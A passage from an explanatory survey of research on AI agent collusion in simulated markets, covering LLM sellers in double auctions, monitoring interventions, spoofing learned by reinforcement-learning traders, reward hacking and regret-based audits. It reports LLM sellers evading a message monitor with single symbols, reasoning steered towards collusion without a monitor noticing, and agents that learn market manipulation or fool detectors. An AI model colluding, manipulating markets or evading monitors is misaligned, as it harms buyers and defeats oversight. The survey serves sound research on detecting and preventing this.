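In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) used language models as both buyers and sellers. Five sellers, who valued each lot of metal at $80, traded with five buyers, who valued it at $100. Each trader could trade one lot per round for 30 rounds. In most of the experiments, sellers could also message each other, so they could collude explicitly rather than tacitly.

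Under "urgency", the sellers' chief executive told them in a message that management was tracking the average price of their completed trades, and that any seller without healthy profit margins would be "decommissioned". Under "oversight", the sellers learned that a regulator was monitoring their messages and could revoke their licences. Another language model read the messages, and if it found clear collusion, all further messages were limited to five characters.

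The published prices and profits make it possible to estimate how many lots were sold and how much buyers gained:

| Condition | Average price | Sellers' total profit | Lots sold, out of 150 (estimate) | Buyers' total gain (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messages allowed | $90.52 | $451 | 43 | $410 |
| No messages | $87.71 | $613 | 79 | $980 |
| Messages and oversight | $86.24 | $365 | 58 | $800 |
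| Messages and urgency | $96.26 | $378 | 23 | $90 |
| Messages, oversight and urgency | $96.16 | $450 | 28 | $110 |

Urgency raised prices sharply, and oversight did almost nothing to prevent this. Buyers lost most of their gains because prices were higher and about half as many trades took place.

The sellers do not seem to have benefited. Their total profit was lower with urgency than without it, although the estimates are too imprecise to be sure. The chief executive's message may explain this. Besides putting the sellers under pressure, it introduced a new measure of success that management was tracking, the average price of completed trades. A seller can raise this average by refusing less profitable trades, and the sellers may simply have been pursuing a higher average.

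Without urgency, oversight lowered prices. The five-character limit on messages may have been enough to do this without the threat of sellers losing their licences, since prices were almost as low when the sellers could not send messages at all. Some sellers tried to get around the limit by sending a single symbol, such as a downward arrow.

High prices in this auction don't necessarily indicate collusion either. With five buyers and five sellers, supply equals demand at any price from $80 to $100. Agrawal and colleagues treat $90 as the competitive price because it is halfway between the two valuations, but a price of $96 could result from hard bargaining by sellers who were not coordinating.

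### Telling agents not to collude

An owner or regulator could also instruct traders not to collude. Riemer, Tosato and colleagues (2026), in *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements*, gave this instruction to sellers based on DeepSeek-R1, but the sellers still tended towards high prices. DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers. Riemer and colleagues could steer this reasoning towards very collusive or very competitive behaviour without another language model detecting the difference in the text.

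They conclude that neither an owner's instructions nor an agent's written reasoning can show that the agent will compete, and that agents should have to pass behavioural tests before making market decisions. They also argue that regulators should assume by default that such agents will collude. Garra's results count against such a broad assumption, since a different DeepSeek model charged less than the Nash price when its instructions mentioned the benefit of undercutting.

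A ban on collusion may fail because it does not specify what a seller should charge. A seller that raises its price without any agreement, and sees its rival do the same, could reasonably conclude that it has obeyed the ban. Instructions that mention the extra sales from a lower price give the seller a reason to compete.

Garra compared a warning with two changes to the market itself. One group of sellers was told that an antitrust regulator was monitoring the market and might impose penalties. A second group was never told about a regulator, but the simulation deducted expected damages from their profits, and the deduction grew with the size and duration of the overcharge. In a third group, another seller joined the market and chose random prices close to the Nash price from before it joined.

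| Intervention | Price index, wording that warns about profitability | Price index, wording that mentions lower prices |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.57 | −0.17 |
| Warning about a regulator | 0.24 | −0.04 |
| Expected damages | 0.08 | −0.09 |
| Random competitor | −0.37 | −0.57 |

The warning helped, but six of the seven markets with the profit-focused wording still had prices above the Nash level. With expected damages, the number fell to three. These groups are small, and Garra describes the results as exploratory. The difference between the two wordings was no longer statistically significant under either the warning or the damages, but a moderate difference could easily go undetected in seven runs.

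Unlike CURB, expected damages depend on the price and not its cause, so they also apply to sellers that overcharge by mistake. However, to calculate them, a regulator would have to know the competitive price, which requires information about costs and demand.

The damages also had a larger effect than their size would suggest. According to Garra's formula, two sellers that both charged 1.65 in every round would still make about 20% more profit after the deduction than at the Nash price. This corresponds to an index of 0.39, compared with the 0.08 the sellers reached. They may not have discovered that a moderately high price was still more profitable. More capable sellers, or the same sellers with more time, might discover this, and a regulator would then need higher damages to get the same result.

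The random competitor lowered prices the most, even though it did not try to undercut anyone. It gave buyers another option, which reduced the Nash price for the other two sellers from 1.47 to 1.39, and they charged even less than that. The index in the table already uses the 1.39 benchmark. Buyers gain from this, but someone has to own and supply the third seller, which makes it a much bigger intervention than adding a line to the instructions.

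## Checking the outcome against the intended objective

Whether an intervention such as Garra's random competitor has worked depends on whom the designer wanted to help. Neither the agents' rewards nor the collusion index contains that information, so a researcher has to supply it before looking at any results. The check then has five steps:

1. State the intended objective without mentioning the reward, and name whose welfare counts.
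2. Calculate the Nash equilibrium and the joint optimum from profits or costs, whatever rewards the agents receive.
3. Train several populations of agents from scratch, freeze their policies and compare each population with the two benchmarks.
4. Measure how much each agent could gain by switching to its best response, both in reward and in true profit or cost.
5. Find out how the agents earned their rewards, and whether they harmed anyone the objective was meant to protect.

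If the outcome is supra-competitive, forced deviations and rematching can help to explain why.

### Whose welfare counts

In the two-period share sale, the best choice of reward depends on first deciding whose objective it should serve. A firm that owns both traders wants the shared reward, while buyers do best under the relative reward.

A designer who cares about accurate prices needs to know why the traders are selling. The price ends up 2 lower under every reward, but it falls fastest under the relative reward and slowest under the shared one. If the traders are selling because they know the share is worth 2 less than its starting price, the relative reward is best because it moves the price toward that value fastest. If they are selling because their owners need cash, and the share is worth as much as before, the whole fall is an error, and the shared reward is best because the error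 grows most slowly.

Real reforms can also help some traders and hurt others. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026) describes research on the Taiwan Stock Exchange, which replaced frequent auctions with continuous trading in 2020. Shares of small and medium-sized companies became easier to trade, and their prices became more efficient. But the benefits went mainly to traders with a speed advantage, while private investors who traded smaller companies' shares lost more than before. A study that measured only price efficiency would have missed those losses.

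### Benchmarks and best responses

In the two-period game, a trader whose rival sells y in the first period minimises its own cost by selling (3 + y)/6. If it sells x instead, switching would save it

best-response gain = 3 × (x − (3 + y)/6)²

Under the shared reward, for example, both traders sell 0.5. The best response is 0.583, and the gain is 3 × 0.083², or 0.021.

| Reward | Sold first | Best response in own cost | Collusion index (on costs) | Best-response gain in own cost | Best-response gain in reward |
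|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | 0.50 | 0.583 | 1 | 0.021 | 0 |
| Own cost | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Relative | 0.667 | 0.611 | −1.8 | 0.009 | 0 |

The last column is zero throughout because each pair is in equilibrium in the game defined by its own rewards. A positive number would mean that at least one agent had not finished learning. The gain in own cost instead shows whether an owner has a reason to change the agent's reward. Under the shared reward, an owner who did so could save 1.4% for as long as the other trader stayed the same.

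The best-response gain does not show whether agents are too restrained or too aggressive. If both traders sold 0.533 first, each could gain 0.009 by switching to its best response, the same as under the relative reward, but their collusion index would be 0.89 instead of −1.8.

The index can also hide differences between traders, because researchers usually calculate it from an average. Suppose one trader sells 0.571 first and the other 0.429. Their average cost is 1.52, so the index is 0, as in the Nash equilibrium, but the first trader pays 1.45 and the second pays 1.59. The first would gain almost nothing by changing its strategy, while the second could save 0.08. Researchers should therefore report results for each agent, including the largest best-response gain.

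Most markets are too complicated to solve with a formula, but a researcher can approximate the Nash equilibrium by freezing one agent, training the other to respond, and repeatedly swapping their roles. In the two-period game, exact best responses starting from 0.5 go to 0.583, 0.597 and 0.5995, so they converge quickly to the equilibrium of 0.6. In other games, they may cycle or end at different equilibria depending on the starting point. Reporting a range of benchmarks is then more honest than reporting a single index.

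To estimate the joint optimum, the researcher can train one program to control all the traders and minimise their combined cost. If the program is poorly trained, its cost will be above the true minimum, and the traders will seem closer to the optimum than they are. For example, if two traders pay 1.51 each and the true optimum is 1.50 each, their true index is 0.5, but the calculated index is 0.67 if the program only gets the cost down to 1.505 each.

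Training can also miss the best response, so the gain it finds is only a lower limit.

### Counting populations instead of episodes

A population is a set of agents that trained together from scratch. Researchers can test one population on thousands of episodes, but every episode uses the same learned policies.

Suppose the collusion index has a standard deviation of 0.2 between populations and 0.5 between test episodes within a population. With ten populations and 1,000 episodes each, the standard error of the average is

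√(0.2²/10 + 0.5²/10,000) = 0.063

If a researcher treated all 10,000 episodes as independent, the calculated standard error would be only 0.005. Running more episodes would hardly reduce the true error, but using forty populations would halve it.

Wang and colleagues report that when dealer A traded alone, its half-spread was 2.480 with a standard deviation of 0.002. That small standard deviation measures only how much one frozen policy varied between episodes.

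The number of populations also limits what a striking result can establish. Bao and Liu describe one run in which the relative reward led an agent to sell everything on the first day. Even an outcome that occurs in only one run in twenty has a 5% chance of appearing in a single run. If all ten of ten runs had ended that way, the same calculation would put the true share of such runs at 74% or more.

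Averages over many populations can hide important differences. Dou and colleagues sorted their 1,000 runs by how the speculators reacted to an unexpected order. At intermediate levels of noise, some runs relied on punishment and others on the learning bias, so the average index combined the two. They also published the range from the 1st to the 99th percentile of runs. Within each run they averaged 10,000 simulated price paths to remove noise, but the number of independent results was still 1,000.

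### Similar quotes, high profits and rising rewards

Studies often rely on signs that are easier to measure than best responses, such as whether the agents behave alike. In the two-period game, both traders follow the same schedule under every reward, so full cooperation and the most wasteful competition would get the same similarity score. Agents that behave differently may also be at the joint optimum. In the Cournot example with a shared reward, one firm could sell all 60 units and the other none.

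Wang and colleagues measured how often two dealers quoted nearly the same prices. Two copies of the self-interested dealer did so 47% of the time, and the other pairings never did. But one of those other pairings, dealer A and the self-interested dealer, had a wider average spread than the two copies.

They also cite the low overlap in trades as a sign of independence. Dealer A and the self-interested dealer both traded on the same side of the market in only about 21% of steps. But the overlap would also be about 21% if each order were equally likely to go to either dealer, whatever prices they charged. Each step averages two orders, split between buyers and sellers, so there are often not enough orders on one side for both dealers to trade.

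High profits are hard to interpret without a benchmark because profit depends on demand as well as on a dealer's quotes. Dealer A's profit rose by 24% in the market with more orders, even though its quotes stayed the same.

A rising reward curve shows that an agent is doing better by its own reward, but not that the market is approaching the designer's goal. The curve may even fall while agents learn well. Suppose two own-cost traders start by selling equal halves, which costs each 1.50. As they learn to respond to each other, they move towards the Nash equilibrium, where each pays 1.52. If the reward is instead *rival's cost − own cost*, two traders with the same schedule always receive zero, so their reward curves would stay flat while their costs rose from 1.50 to 1.56.

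### Profit by forbidden means

An agent can also earn a high reward in a way its owner never wanted. One example is spoofing, in which a trader places orders that it intends to cancel before anyone can trade against them. The orders create a false impression of supply or demand. US law prohibits spoofing.

In *Learning Not to Spoof*, Byrd (2022) began with a hand-coded spoofer. The spoofer bought shares, placed further buy orders just below the best bid, and waited for other traders to react to the apparent demand by bidding more. It then sold its shares at the higher price and cancelled the remaining orders.

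The simulated market also had 1,000 slower traders and ten fast ones that predicted prices from the displayed orders. The spoofer profited at the expense of the fast traders. The slower traders gained on average, presumably because the fast ones could no longer exploit them as easily. A researcher who only counted how many traders gained or lost would therefore have judged the spoofing beneficial.

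Byrd then replaced the spoofer with a reinforcement-learning agent. Its reward was the gain or loss on each completed position, minus a small fee for every message to the exchange. It could buy immediately, offer to buy slightly below the market price, sell, cancel its orders, update them or do nothing. Each action is ordinary by itself, but the agent learned to combine them into spoofing, which was the most profitable strategy.

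To discourage this, Byrd trained a detector on sequences of twenty actions, some of them from the hand-written spoofer. The detector's output Θ lies between 0 and 1, and the agent's reward for a profitable sale became

new reward = profit × (1 − Θ)

If an honest sale earns 100 and a spoofed sale earns 150, the honest sale gives a higher reward once the spoofed sale's Θ exceeds one third. With the detector's guidance, the agent avoided spoofing and still made a profit, though a smaller one.

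But because the detector is part of the reward, an agent may learn to fool it. Byrd mentions earlier work in which a spoofing program learned to disguise itself as a market maker. A detector trained on one style of spoofing may also miss another. A researcher should therefore test the final agent with a separate detector and check whether other traders still lose money after it cancels orders.

### Why a backtest can miss manipulation

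In *Does an artificial intelligence perform market manipulation with its own discretion?* (2020), Mizuta searched for trading plans with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly selects and recombines the most successful ones. Over 15 million simulation runs, it discovered a plan that manipulated prices for profit. The same kind of search found no manipulation in a backtest, where a program trades against recorded prices that do not react to its orders.

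A backtest free of manipulation is not evidence that a profit reward is safe. A program that keeps learning after deployment may learn to manipulate the market only then.

Conditions in real markets may favour learning to spoof. *Learning Unfair Trading* (Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard, 2015) used reinforcement learning to study what encourages traders to spoof. *Can Algorithms Learn to Manipulate the Order Book in Electronic Markets?* (Cartea, 2023) derived conditions under which a learning algorithm will learn to do so. According to data from the US stock exchange Nasdaq, its market conditions are conducive to this learning. The finding does not show that any trading firm's program has learned to spoof.

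### Losing money to move a benchmark

A trader can also profit outside the market it manipulates. Some contracts pay according to a financial benchmark, such as an average of recent transaction prices. A trader with such a contract may accept losses in the market to move the benchmark.

*Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark* (Shearer and Rauterberg, 2022) simulated a manipulator with holdings of this kind, using both simple rules and deep reinforcement learning. The manipulator earned less from its trades, and the traders' combined gains in the market fell. But the manipulator gained so much from the benchmark that the traders' total, including those gains, rose.

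The traders' total welfare leaves out whoever holds the other side of the benchmark contract. Suppose the manipulator loses 30 in the market, other traders lose 10, and the contract pays the manipulator an extra 100. The traders gain 60 in total, but including the person who pays the 100 turns this into a net loss of 40. Before adding up welfare, a researcher therefore has to list both the agents in the simulation and the contracts that depend on the simulated price.

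### A formal definition of reward hacking

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) compares the reward an agent receives with a second function that represents the true objective. The pair is hackable if some change of policy would increase the expected total reward but reduce the expected total of the true objective.

If one firm owns both traders in the two-period game, rewarding each trader for lowering its own cost is hackable, because a trader can increase its reward while raising the firm's combined cost. For example, if both traders sell 0.5 in the first period and one switches to 0.583, that trader's cost falls by 0.021 but the combined cost rises by 0.021.

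Skalse and colleagues prove that if an agent can choose any policy, including random mixtures of actions, a pair of reward functions is unhackable only if both rank all policies the same way or one gives every policy the same value. Leaving a minor term out of the reward is therefore usually enough to make it hackable. A harmful policy then exists, but an agent may not find it.

Skalse and colleagues show that useful unhackable pairs of reward functions do exist when the agent can choose only from a limited set of policies. In Byrd's market, for instance, a designer could prevent the agent from placing buy orders while it is trying to sell. This would rule out the spoofing strategy that the agent learned, but also some honest trades.

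The definition covers a single agent in a fixed environment, so it misses one way several agents can fail. Suppose two owners each want to minimise their own cost, and each agent is rewarded for exactly that. Neither reward is hackable, because it is identical to the owner's objective. Yet when both agents move from equal sales to the Nash equilibrium, both owners pay more. This problem comes from how the agents affect each other, so improving each reward separately would not solve it.

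### Auditing prices through regret

A regulator checking a pricing program may have sales data but no simulator. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, propose an audit for this situation based on regret. Bichler and colleagues give the usual definition of regret, which is the profit the best fixed price in hindsight would have earned minus the seller's actual profit.

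Hartline and colleagues use a stricter measure called calibrated regret. For each price the seller charged, the auditor looks only at the rounds with that price and estimates whether a different price would have earned more in those rounds. The seller passes if no such change would have raised profit noticeably.

The calculation keeps rivals' past prices fixed, so it ignores any retaliation that a price cut might have provoked. This makes it different from the best-response gain in a repeated market, which takes the rival's reactions into account. In Calvano and colleagues' market, the two measures give:

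| Both sellers' behaviour | Collusion index | Regret per round | Best-response gain per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always charge the Nash price, 1.473 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Charge 1.925 and play grim trigger | 1 | 0.075 | 0 |
| Always charge 1.925, whatever the rival does | 1 | 0.075 | 0.075 |

The sellers that use grim trigger have no reason to cut their prices, but they fail the audit because a price of 1.66 would have earned 0.412 instead of 0.337 against the rival's actual price. The sellers that never retaliate fail too. The audit therefore detects both tacit collusion and accidental overpricing but does not distinguish between them. A regulator who wants to protect buyers may not mind, but a seller with poor software would fail even if it did not intend to overcharge.

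The first version of the audit works only if the program sometimes tries every price, because the auditor estimates what a price would have earned from the rounds in which the program charged it. If a program charges 1.66 in 1% of rounds, the auditor needs about 100,000 potential buyers in total to get the roughly 1,000 at that price required to estimate the profit at that price with a standard error of 0.01.

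Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, relax this requirement. Their auditor calculates the highest regret consistent with the data, and a seller passes only if that figure is low. They also explain that the stricter measure is necessary because, if a program only does as well as the best fixed price, a rival can still manipulate it into charging supra-competitive prices.

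Hartline, Wang and Zhang acknowledge that sellers can cheat by exaggerating their costs. In the example, the true cost is 1. If a seller claimed a cost of 1.53, charging 1.925 would appear to be the best response to a rival's price of 1.925, and the seller would pass. The regulator therefore needs independent evidence of what costs are reasonable.

Low regret also does not guarantee low prices. When Wu and colleagues' trading venue divided orders equally, the widest spread was every dealer's best choice. Dealers who quoted it would have zero regret, although customers would pay as much as the rules allowed. An auditor who checks only the dealers' behaviour would overlook the allocation rule that causes the problem.

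### What three studies checked

Of the three studies in the following table, Dou and colleagues carried out the most checks.

| Check | Bao and Liu | Wang and colleagues | Dou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effects on others | None | Average spread | Other traders' losses, liquidity and price accuracy |
| Nash equilibrium | No | No | Yes |
| Joint optimum | Only the optimum for a single trader | Only the results of a lone dealer | Yes |
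| Best-response gain | No | No | Small deviations only |
| Forced deviation | No | No | Yes |
| Independent training runs | No repeats reported | No repeats reported | 1,000 per setting |

The entry for best-response gain matters because Dou and colleagues call the punishment outcome approximately a Nash equilibrium, but their test shows only that speculators would not gain from slightly different strategies. A very different strategy might still be profitable. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found this for pricing agents that could not profit from a single price cut.

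The most useful addition to Bao and Liu's study would be repeated training with a Nash benchmark for two sellers. Wang and colleagues could test for competition by freezing each dealer in turn and training a new one against it.

### What simulators leave out

A study that passes every check still describes only its own simulated market. Dorner argues that many studies of collusion use markets that simple algorithms can handle, and so avoid problems that make learning difficult in practice. But making a market more detailed does not always reduce collusion. When Dou and colleagues let speculators remember more past prices or orders, collusion through punishment became stronger. Their results also held when the market maker used Q-learning.

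ABIDES, an open-source simulator that Byrd, Hybinette and Balch introduced in 2019, is much more detailed. It processes individual orders and models the time messages take to reach the exchange. In Byrd's spoofing experiments, the learning agent's messages took 33 billionths of a second to arrive, while those of the ten fast traders took 21 to 399 millionths of a second.

The other traders in such experiments usually follow fixed rules. In the spoofing study, for example, the fast traders kept reacting to displayed orders even though this cost them money. Real firms would probably change their programs or stop trading, which could make spoofing less profitable. A more realistic test would let the victims learn too and measure the manipulator's profit again.

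Realistic prices do not prove that the simulated traders are realistic. Aldridge describes a 1993 experiment by Gode and Sunder in which traders made random bids and offers, restricted only by a rule against trading at a loss. The market was nearly as efficient as one with human traders. A simulator can therefore reproduce some features of a real market even if its traders would respond quite differently from real ones to a new rival or rule.

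Most of these simulations also have only one place to trade. Real investors can choose among public exchanges, dark pools (venues that hide orders until they execute) and dealers who quote prices on request. If learning dealers widened their spreads on one venue, some customers could go elsewhere. A simulation without this option may overstate how much the dealers can charge.

Speed can instead raise the benchmark spread. When news changes the value of a share, fast traders race to buy or sell at old quotes before the market maker can update them. Aldridge reports that these races last only microseconds but account for a substantial part of trading on the London Stock Exchange. Market makers need wider spreads to cover the resulting losses. The Nash spread from a simulator without such races would therefore be too low for a real market, and a researcher who applied it there could mistake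 ordinary costs for collusion.

Data from real markets avoid these simplifications but contain less information about the agents. Bichler and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues (2024). In local markets with two stations, margins rose by 28% when both adopted pricing software, while stations without a local competitor did not raise their prices. This suggests that the software weakened competition rather than just finding better prices for each station. But market data do not include the programs' reward functions or their responses to untried prices, so researchers cannot use the data to calculate the best-response gain.
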